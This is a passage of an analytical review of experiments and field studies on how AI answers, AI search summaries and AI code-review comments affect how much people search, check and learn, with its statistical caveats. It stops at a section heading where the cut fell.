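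Security research has concentrated on writing and repairing code rather than on reviewing it from a list of problems. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which tests people who repair security flaws with an AI's help, summarises the earlier work. In a study by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Two other studies found little difference or a benefit on one task. The study closest to a review was by Steenhoek and colleagues, who watched 17 professional developers use a tool that flagged possible security flaws in their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. Checking a list like that takes time, even before the reader looks for what it left out.

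The largest trial comes from peer review of scientific papers, but it tested a different use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a leading machine learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers that year. The researchers randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Allowing language models made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence.

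Neither policy let reviewers ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, so the experiment does not test what happens when a reviewer starts from an AI's list. Some reviewers did so anyway or broke other rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use, which blurs the comparison between the policies. The experiment also measured scores, decisions, confidence, length and perceived quality, but not how many flaws reviewers caught or missed.

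Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at another large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 unaided human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. If that is typical, an AI's list could leave out many problems and still help, because unaided reviewers would have caught few of them anyway.

Other conferences have tried AI reviews without measuring this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI conference in which an AI system reviewed the submissions. Its developers had tested the system on papers with planted errors. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI's reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) tested AI feedback on about 20,000 human-written reviews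 at ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and more informative. These reviewers had already formed their own view of the paper, and the feedback was meant to make their comments clearer and easier to act on, not to point out flaws they had missed.

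## Experiments comparing AI answers with web search

The code reviewers could see the whole program. Someone who asks a chatbot which car to buy or whether a sunscreen is safe has no such document, and without the chatbot would often use a search engine. Several experiments have therefore randomly assigned people to use either an AI or a search engine. The search-engine group shows how well people do without the AI, which is *s* in the opening section's formula. Some of these experiments measured how much people searched, some what they ended up with, and a few both.

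### Choosing a car with an AI search tool

In the first experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 Americans imagined running a delivery service and chose the better SUV in each of five pairs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. Some participants used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The others used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5, answered in plain sentences and could not refer back to earlier questions.

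The first four pairs were popular models that the AI tool usually got right. The researchers chose the fifth because it included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The task required the cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool often gave the figure with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
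| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Details in each query, out of 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct choices on the four routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

A query that named both vehicles and both measurements and asked for the calculation counted as having five details. People with the AI tool included more details in each query, made fewer queries and finished in about half the time. They scored three points higher on the routine pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. On the fifth pair, they chose correctly about half as often as people with the search engine.

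People who made more queries were more likely to get the fifth pair right, but checking did not explain the difference. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 made a single query, and 23 of them chose the wrong vehicle because the answer supported that choice. Most of the 23 had pasted the task's instructions into the search box. Eleven people made four or more queries, and all of them chose correctly. The tool never gave them a wrong figure, probably because they asked about one vehicle and one measurement at a time. Nobody who received the wrong cargo space asked for it again, although it was abnormally small for a large vehicle.

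People who used the AI tool rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's. Spatharioti and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI group did not notice the errors. But people gave this rating after five tasks, four of which went without trouble, so it is weak evidence about the remaining one. The wrong choices people made in that task are better evidence that they missed the errors.

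The experiment counted only commission errors, which come from wrong answers rather than incomplete ones, so its evidence on omissions is indirect. Most people decided after one query, and someone who does that will also miss whatever the answer left out.

Even that inference needs care, because the car task clearly ends once someone has the two ratios. The designer who asks a chatbot for the problems in her contract has no clear sign that she has found them all, so she might search for longer. GPT-3.5 is also obsolete, so the 47% doesn't show how often current tools would mislead people about cars. The experiment is more useful as a record of what people did when a tool misled them.

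### Marking the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check. The 120 participants used an AI tool, this time running on GPT-3, to choose between two SUVs in each of three pairs. One group saw plain text. In another group's answers, a figure appeared in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks. The probability is the model's estimate of how likely the number is to come next in the text, which may be related to the chance that the number is true but is not quite the same.

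The tool mostly gave correct figures for the first two pairs. On the third pair, its first answer often contained a wrong figure that the model had given a low probability. People who saw plain text chose correctly 26% of the time on that pair, compared with 58% for those who saw red and green marks and 53% for those who saw only red marks.

The marks worked by prompting follow-up searches. Among people who saw plain text, 19 asked the full question in their first query on both the second and third pairs. All 19 got a correct answer on the second pair and a wrong one on the third, but only two asked a meaningful follow-up each time. Among people who saw the marks and asked the full question first, the share who followed up rose from 21% (5 of 24) on the second pair to 48% (15 of 31) on the third.

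Following up was more useful in the experiment than it usually is. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. Outside the laboratory, the same model might repeat its mistake when asked again. Even with this advantage, about half of the people in the experiment who had asked the full question did not follow up when the answer was unreliable.

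Highlighting is harder to apply to omissions, because a tool can colour only the words in its answer. But the experiment shows that people will search again if given a specific reason to.

### Fewer points after the same twenty minutes

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) came closer to measuring missed content. In spring 2023, the study asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend who was worried that the mineral nanoparticles in some sunscreens might harm his health. Researchers disagree about whether they do. The students had exactly 20 minutes to research the question, 47 of them with Google and 44 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Afterwards, they wrote a recommendation with reasons, without access to the websites or the chat.

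Stadler and colleagues scored each recommendation by how many of seven relevant points it mentioned. They drew up the points with help from nanotechnology experts and by reading what the students had written. One point was that sprays are risky because people can inhale the particles. Others were that a coating could reduce the risks and that the particles may be dangerous only if the skin is damaged.

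Students who had used Google mentioned an average of 1.87 of the seven points, and students who had used ChatGPT mentioned 1.20. The gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind, but with a sample of 91 the plausible range is roughly 0.3 to 1.1 points. No student in either group mentioned more than four.

On the experiment's measure, students who used ChatGPT ended up with less than those who used a search engine. The experiment didn't test whether they also searched less, because everyone had the same 20 minutes and the researchers kept no record of what the students typed or opened. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that students with ChatGPT may have needed much less time and then had to wait until the 20 minutes were up.

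The students with ChatGPT reported less mental effort. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the subject as less complex (3.16 against 4.43) and the relevant information as easier to pick out (3.00 against 3.96). The largest gap was in the effort students put into understanding and connecting the material (3.14 against 4.79). Stadler and colleagues conclude that this difference fully explains why the ChatGPT group mentioned fewer points.

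The researchers' analysis doesn't show that mental effort fully explains the effect of the search tool. They split the effect into a part that ran through mental effort (0.15) and a part that did not (0.19). The second part was larger but not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to treat it as zero on that basis. They also measured effort without varying it, so students who found more to write about may have felt that they had worked harder as a result.

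There is also a simpler possibility, which is that ChatGPT's answers left out some of the seven points. The formula in the opening section assumes that the user keeps everything the AI lists. That is reasonable for the designer, whose list stays on her screen, but not for students writing from memory. If *k* is the share of the AI's points that the person goes on to use, the total becomes

*kr* + (1 − *r*)*q*

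If the students found nothing beyond ChatGPT's answers, so that *q* is zero, an average of 1.2 points mentioned could have different explanations, which can't be told apart without the chats. ChatGPT may have given four of the seven points and the students used 30% of those, in which case the main problem is that they forgot or ignored what they read. Or it may have given two and the students used 60%, in which case the main problem is that ChatGPT left most of the points out.

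Mentioning more points did not clearly lead to different advice. In the ChatGPT group, 28 of 44 students recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of 47 in the Google group, and the difference could be due to chance. Because the question has no agreed answer, the experiment can't show that either group advised Paul badly. But a friend who prefers spray sunscreen would want to know about inhaling the particles, whatever the recommendation.

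### The same facts as links or as a summary

Giving everyone the same facts is one way to test whether gaps in the answer are to blame. Melumad and Yun (2025) did this as part of a larger project, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. The paper reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who researched a topic with either AI summaries or web links and then wrote advice about it.

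Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several experiments comparing AI answers with web search. In the first, 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT to research planting a vegetable garden, imagining that a friend wanted to plant one. In the second, 1,979 people could type only one query each, and all received the same results regardless of what they typed. Some saw the results as a series of linked websites and others as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google search results with Google's AI Overviews for advice on living more healthily.

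Across the experiments, people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They then put less thought and time into their advice, which was shorter and more like other people's. Recipients were less likely to adopt it. Melumad and Yun report that the loss of depth occurred even when both formats contained the same core facts.

If so, missing facts can't be the whole explanation, and people can learn less from a summary even when it is as complete as the links. In the revised formula, *k* was lower for the summary. The websites may still have contained examples and details beyond the core facts, which would explain some of the richer advice.

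In another experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that gave links to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of them, a direct measure of follow-up search. This suggested a lack of motivation to learn more, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. But people advising an imaginary friend about vegetables have little reason to open a second source, and Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The researchers found the same pattern with topics of high personal relevance, which partly answers this objection.

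The project therefore measured both how much people searched and what they produced afterwards. Unlike Stadler and colleagues, it did not measure missed content by scoring people against a list of points. Sparse advice may omit something the friend needs, such as when to plant after the last frost, or it may contain the three steps that matter and leave out padding. The recipients' reluctance to adopt it is some evidence that it left out more than padding, though people may also prefer longer advice because it looks more thorough.

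### When the question narrows the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. People outside a laboratory choose their own questions, and a question can leave out half of the subject before any tool answers it. Leung and Urminsky (2025) investigated this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

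In one of the studies, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was and wrote the search term they would use to find out more. The more harmful they believed it to be, the more their search terms were about risks rather than benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had written the term to confirm what they already believed, so the bias seems mostly unintentional, which makes it harder to correct.

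Leung and Urminsky then tested whether one-sided search terms change what people believe. They had 1,658 people search Google with one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up test, the researchers showed 251 people identical results but let them think the results came from different terms. Their beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results, not the wording of the term, had changed beliefs in the main studies.

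AI answers had a similar effect. When 774 people read ChatGPT's replies to opposite terms, their beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies briefly mentioned the opposing view. For instance, the reply about the health benefits of caffeine also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

The effect can extend to people's choices. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

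The most relevant result on follow-up search comes from a study of 130 people, who all rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote their own search terms and searched. Half then did a second search. If people had noticed that their first search was one-sided and corrected for it, their final beliefs should have depended less on their initial beliefs. Instead, the correlation between initial and final beliefs was higher after two searches (0.73) than after one (0.58). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the study is too small to show that second searches never help.

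Still, it points to the importance of where people look, which counts of queries and minutes don't measure. How much a follow-up search adds, *q*, depends on this as well as on how long they look. If the chatbot's list is full of payment problems and the designer's next question is also about payment, she can search for another half hour without getting closer to finding the indemnity.

Leung and Urminsky ran the experiment that comes closest to testing incomplete AI answers. They asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental ability, then randomly assigned each person to have it answered by one of two versions of a ChatGPT-based chatbot. They instructed the narrow version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broad version to cover pros and cons from several perspectives. Both versions kept their answers to about 250 words.

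People who read the broad answers had a more positive view afterwards of how mental ability changes with age than people who read the narrow ones (3.98 against 3.40, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations). Yet the two groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant. People with the narrow answer seem not to have felt that anything was missing, like the readers of half an article about the fictional school. They also had no other version to compare it with, since nobody saw both.

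The experiment measured changes in belief, however, not how many facts people missed. There is no correct score for how age affects the mind, so the results can't show which group ended up better informed. A chatbot that has to list pros and cons may also give the weaker side more space than it deserves. Each participant asked one question and read one answer, so the study did not measure whether the narrow answer led people to search less.

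### When searching less is a gain

*Easy Come, Easy Go?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between chatbots and search engines as a trade-off between efficiency and depth of processing. Efficiency is valuable, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants did not need deep knowledge of SUVs. On the routine pairs, they chose correctly as often with the AI tool as with the search engine, took half the time, and rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for the search engine. Their shorter search hardly counts as a failure to check, because a longer one would have led to the same vehicle.

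The AI tool saved 1.8 minutes per choice but lowered the chance of a correct decision by 46 percentage points on pairs like the fifth. If one choice in five is like that, as in the experiment, the tool causes about 9 extra wrong decisions per 100 choices, so it is worth using only if a wrong decision does less harm than losing about 20 minutes. If one choice in a hundred is like that, the threshold rises to about six and a half hours.

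| Share of choices where the tool misleads | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 choices | Cost of a wrong decision at which the time saved breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 92 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 23 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 hours 31 minutes |

For trivia or a recipe, a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes, so the tool is clearly the better choice. The wrong van for a delivery business costs far more than six hours of work, so a few more minutes of checking would be worthwhile even with a tool that rarely misleads people. The same reasoning applies to omissions, as when the designer weighed £100 of reading time against a £1,000 problem. This reasoning assumes that people won't check less as the tool improves, which is doubtful.

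Web search is also an imperfect standard. In a study from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to evaluate a false or misleading news story became 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe it. For true stories, the increase was 7.2 points. Searching can therefore make people more confident in whatever they are checking, and an AI answer that replaces a bad search may do no harm. Searching was unusually easy in the car experiment because manufacturers publish cargo measurements and comparison sites list them side by side.

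People's preference for AI tools in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. A field experiment on Google's AI Overviews, which its researchers describe in ProMarket, found no measurable improvement in perceived search quality.

Outside experiments, people can use both tools, and Stadler and colleagues point out that limiting them to one is artificial. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a hybrid approach in which students clarify the problem or draft an answer with AI, then confirm the facts with a search engine. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on Melumad and Yun's work for Science News Explores, says people don't need to give up chatbots. They could follow the links or check the facts, he says, though the research shows that they don't naturally do so.

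### Deleting true items from an answer

The direct test of whether incomplete answers make people miss things would be to delete some true items from a complete AI answer and count how many of those items people went on to find. None of these experiments did that. Car buyers saw a false figure, students used whatever ChatGPT told them, and the two chatbots for questions about ageing differed in balance as well as in what they left out.

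A direct test could use the designer's contract. Lawyers would first agree on its ten problems. One group of participants would then read the contract without a list, and another would read it with an AI's list of nine of the problems, with the missing one chosen at random. If people without a list found the indemnity 50% of the time, and people whose list lacked it found it 40% of the time, the list would have lowered the rate of finding it by 10 percentage points.

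Choosing the deleted item at random would avoid the main weakness of the code review experiment, because the deleted items would be no harder to find, on average, than those left on the list. Researchers could also delete only serious problems, or only obscure ones, to see whether people notice some gaps more easily than others.

The test would need many more people than the code review experiment had. With one deleted item per person, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. Deleting several items from each list would reduce that number, but it might also make the lists more obviously incomplete.

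Participants would also have to be free to stop when they liked, unlike the students in Stadler and colleagues' study, because a fixed session would hide any tendency to finish early. If the researchers recorded which clauses each person opened, they could distinguish someone who never reached the indemnity clause from someone who read it but raised no concern because the AI hadn't mentioned it.

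## Browsing records and workplace surveys

In the laboratory comparisons of chatbots and search engines, researchers chose the tool and usually the topic. Browsing records are better evidence of how much people search in ordinary life, because they cover people who ask their own questions and stop when they like.

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. The records contained 68,879 Google searches. Pew ran each search again in April and found that 18% produced an AI Overview.

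People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of other pages. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, so the session figures may include people who briefly switched to another app.

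### Why Pew's figures cannot show cause

Pew compared searches with and without a summary, but the two groups contained different kinds of searches. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants to open a website, while someone who types "when do the clocks go back" wants a date and might not have clicked anything even if Google had shown only links.

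This difference alone could produce Pew's result. In the table, which uses invented click rates, 200 of 1,000 searches are quick questions. People click a result after 4% of those and 16% of the other 800. The summary has no effect on clicks for either kind of search.

| Kind of search | Searches with a summary | Clicks | Searches without a summary | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 120 | 4.8 | 80 | 3.2 |
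| Other searches | 60 | 9.6 | 740 | 118.4 |
| All searches | 180 | 14.4 (8%) | 820 | 121.6 (15%) |

Pew found that people click after 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. The rate is lower with a summary because quick questions make up most of those searches.

Running the searches again weeks later also introduced errors, because Google may have shown a summary in April that it hadn't shown in March, or the reverse. These errors would tend to shrink the gap between the two sets. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google objected to Pew's methodology and called its sample of searches skewed.

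### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026.

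The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For 374, it deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few of them could have adjusted their behaviour to suit the experiment.

The researchers could tell when the extension had deleted a summary that Google would have shown, so they could compare the same kind of search in both groups. The table gives the results from their April draft. In a zero-click search, the person opens no outside website from the results page.

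| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that triggered no summary** | | |
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In those searches, people who saw the summary clicked 38% less often than people who did not, and their share of zero-click searches was a third higher. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, with slightly larger estimates of 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

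These are relative changes. The zero-click share rose by 18 percentage points, so about three-quarters of the zero-click searches on pages with a summary would probably have ended without a click anyway.

The searches that triggered no summary are a check on the method. The extension did not change those pages, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often. They did, apart from small differences that could be due to chance.

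Pew's problem made little difference in this experiment. Among the people with summaries, searches that triggered one drew 40% fewer clicks than the others (0.38 against 0.63), close to the 38% fall in the randomised comparison. In this sample, the searches that trigger summaries would therefore have drawn nearly as many clicks as the others if Google had shown only links.

Pew's click rates are still far lower than Agarwal and Sen's. Pew found a click after 15% of searches without a summary, compared with about half in the experiment. The samples differed, and Pew counted a click only if the next page matched a link it found when it reran the search in April. If Google's links had changed by then, Pew would have counted some real clicks as visits to unrelated sites.

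### Which visits disappeared

The summaries made people less likely to open any website, but had little effect on how many they opened when they did. With the summary, 28% of searches led to at least one click, compared with 46% without it. Searches with at least one click averaged about 1.4 clicks with the summary and about 1.3 without it.

Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. When the extension hid a summary in that position, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When it hid one lower down, clicks hardly changed (0.68 and 0.69). Google may put summaries lower for different kinds of question, so moving them down the page might not restore the clicks. The link directly below a top summary lost the most, with 0.12 clicks per search when people saw the summary and 0.23 when they didn't.

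According to PPC Land's account of the June revision, the loss was large for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The designer's search for what an indemnity clause means would be informational. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or by people looking to buy something, though they had fewer of these to analyse.

People who were more comfortable with AI tools lost about 0.28 clicks per search, compared with 0.15 for others. People over 37 lost about 0.32, compared with 0.18 for younger people. The difference between people who trusted AI information more and those who trusted it less could be due to chance.

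Over the two weeks, people with hidden summaries made about seven or eight more visits to outside websites from searches that triggered a summary. People who saw the summaries made about 51 visits from all their searches, so hiding them added roughly 15%. People with hidden summaries made about five fewer searches than the other group's average of 98, but the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so the number of searches did not clearly change. There is no good evidence that people who saw summaries made up for opening fewer pages by searching more.

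If summaries removed only visits in which people glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged on average. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared the time people spent on the websites they opened, how often they went back to the results, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. So the missing visits were probably about as engaged as the rest, which is evidence that the summaries replaced some real reading.

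### Equal satisfaction and the people who left AI Mode

After the two weeks, the groups with and without summaries gave almost identical ratings of their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it, all about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries divert visits from websites without a measurable benefit to users.

The ratings are less informative about whether people missed anything. People who saw summaries opened fewer pages and felt just as well served. This could be because the summaries told them everything they needed, or because they couldn't tell what they had missed, like the readers who saw only half the arguments about the fictional school. The survey also asked about two weeks of searching as a whole, so a few bad answers among a hundred searches would hardly affect the ratings.

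People in the AI Mode group were much more likely to leave. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed one that switched AI Mode off. Those who stayed averaged 0.36 clicks on outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google with summaries. They rated satisfaction, quality and ease at around 3 out of 5.

Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the experiment as exploratory. The people who left were probably the ones who most disliked AI Mode, so the average user would probably have rated it even lower. The clicks are harder to interpret. Those who stayed may be people who are content to read an AI's answer and who click less than others on any version of Google, which would make AI Mode's effect look larger than it is. But the researchers counted every click in a conversation as belonging to one search, which would make the effect look smaller.

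### What the clicks leave out

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is strong evidence that AI summaries reduce one kind of follow-up search, opening websites. But browsing records, including theirs, cannot show whether anyone missed something.

If a summary never prompts a click that wouldn't have happened otherwise, then out of 100 searches that trigger one, people open no website after 54, whether or not they see the summary. In those 54 cases, the summary may well add to what people learn, since they would otherwise have only glanced at the results page. After 28 searches, people open a website either way. After the other 18, they would have opened at least one page, but the summary leads them to open none.

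The harm is most likely in those 18 searches, but the records don't show how often it happens, because a search without a click is recorded the same way whether or not the person missed something important. Suppose the designer searches for the meaning of "indemnity", reads that she would have to cover the client's costs if someone sued over her work, and stops. If the page she would have opened says the same thing at greater length, she has saved time. But if it adds that people often negotiate a cap on the amount, she has missed something that could save her thousands of pounds.

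The records could also miss checking that people do elsewhere. The designer might read about indemnities on her phone or ask a friend who is a lawyer. Agarwal and Sen asked participants whether they had moved to other browsers or devices and found no meaningful difference between the groups with and without summaries, so switching is unlikely to explain the drop in clicks.

Clicks don't show how carefully someone read a page, or whether they read the results without clicking. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered how far people scroll down the results page as a main outcome, which would indicate how many of the other results they passed. The April draft of their paper, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, left that analysis for a later version.

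The same method could test for missed information directly. Researchers could ask participants a few questions about a recent search, such as whether the normal range of a liver test depends on age and sex. If people with summaries gave worse answers than people without them, clicking less would have left them less informed.

### Studies of website traffic

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States several months before other countries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare daily views of 52,262 English Wikipedia articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after the American launch in March 2024. They estimate that the summaries reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The relative fall was largest for articles on culture and much smaller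 for science and technology, perhaps because a short summary can replace some articles better than others.

The 15% figure depends on the choice to compare the number of views lost, even though English articles started with almost ten times as many views as those in the other editions. English articles fell from an average of 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. Articles in the other editions lost about 21 views a day. The difference of 221 views is 15% of the original English average.

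In percentage terms, English views fell by 17% and views of the other editions by about 14%, so the extra English loss was only about 4%. Compared with the Japanese and Portuguese editions alone, which fell less than the others, it was about 8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer to count views because publishers earn money from each visit and because proportional methods can mislead when groups differ so much in size. They use proportional models as a secondary check. But a general decline in reading Wikipedia would more naturally reduce each edition's views by a similar percentage than by a similar number, so the 15% estimate may be too high.

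Industry studies report larger falls, but most compare clicks before and after summaries appeared. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found a 61% fall in the click rate for searches with summaries between June 2024 and September 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the same agency found that the click rate for searches without summaries fell by 41% in a year. Something else must also have been reducing clicks, so the summaries can't account for the whole 61% fall.

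UCLA Anderson Review also describes a study in which Padilla, Lam and colleagues followed 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots in the first year after ChatGPT's release. These new users searched the web as much as before for about five months, but then their searches began to fall, eventually by 21.7%. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

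The researchers interpret the delay as a period in which people learned which questions a chatbot answered well, and then stopped checking its answers with a web search. That fits the laboratory finding that people search less when they have learned that a second target is rare. But the records don't show which of the searches people stopped making would have been checks on a chatbot's answer, and which would have been new questions that they now took to the chatbot first. People also chose when to start using a chatbot, and other changes in their lives, such as a new job, could have affected both that choice and how much they searched.

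### What developers say about their own reviews

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they check less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, followed by a survey of 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. The survey went to a random sample of people who reviewed code, and about 9% responded. Because it had two versions and some optional questions, between about 640 and 1,200 people answered each question in the middle column of the table.

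| What developers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI-written code | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% | not asked | not asked |
| Worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% | not asked | not asked |
| Did a less thorough review than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
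| Received a change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |

More than half of these developers therefore knew that the AI's comments were regularly incomplete, and nearly half suspected that relying on them had weakened their own reviews. The 54% who said the AI missed important issues must have found those issues themselves or heard about them later, so some independent checking still went on.

Among developers who responded to AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. This protects them from acting on wrong comments (commission errors) but not from missing problems the AI didn't mention (omission errors).

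Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Both findings can be true if the AI finds more problems than a developer would alone. The overall review can then improve even as the developer's own part of it gets weaker, as happened with the people who edited CriticGPT's critiques. The developers may also be wrong about quality, since the researchers did not count the bugs that got through.

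The less thorough reviews are even harder to blame on AI review, because the company's developers were also writing code with AI, which left reviewers with more and larger changes to read under more pressure. A developer who skims 2,000 lines because three colleagues are waiting would do so without an AI's comments too. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because a heavy workload had led them to try it.

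Developers offered helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for overreliance.

### What practitioners write in public

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. They had a language model label a sample of 3,100 and used the labels to build a theory of how AI changes code review. The lead researcher is not the Agarwal of the search experiment.

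In the writers' accounts, reviewers with too much code to read skim it, and tired reviewers care less about doing the job well. Polished code makes this worse because it looks as if a competent person has already thought it through. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Other writers said they had become more suspicious of AI code and read it line by line.

The writers disagreed about whether reviews done entirely by AI improve code quality. Some cited high bug detection rates, while others said the tools catch style problems but miss serious faults that appear only under heavy use. Agarwal and colleagues treat these claims as arguments to test, because the writing over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of it.

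The same team also examined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The results complicate the idea that people steadily stop checking. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people, possibly because teams learned that they had been checking too little.

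But Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the person who had set the AI to work was the only reviewer for 40.1% of AI-written changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones, so some of the reviews were hardly independent. A record that someone reviewed a change doesn't show how much of it they read.

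### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work, and said whether they had thought critically each time and whether the AI had made critical thinking take more or less effort.

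People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. If the same pattern applies to incomplete answers, the designer is least likely to question the chatbot's list when she trusts the chatbot and knows little about contracts, which is also when she would struggle most to spot a gap.

These are correlations between people's own ratings. Someone may be confident in the AI because the task is easy, such as rewording an email, and easy tasks need less critical thinking. Microsoft Research, where several of the study's researchers work, says the survey suggests that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes than when the stakes are higher. That can be a sensible way to spend limited time if people judge the stakes correctly, but the designer who has never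 heard of an indemnity clause will underestimate what is at stake in her contract.

Critical thinking is also broader than looking for what is missing. Lee and colleagues include setting goals, refining requests and checking answers against other sources. They distinguish a lack of critical thinking from overreliance, which they define as accepting an *incorrect* AI recommendation. In their example, someone who accepts an answer that is correct but only just good enough shows a lack of critical thinking but not overreliance. An incomplete answer can also be correct but only just good enough.

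### Why people are poor witnesses to what they overlooked

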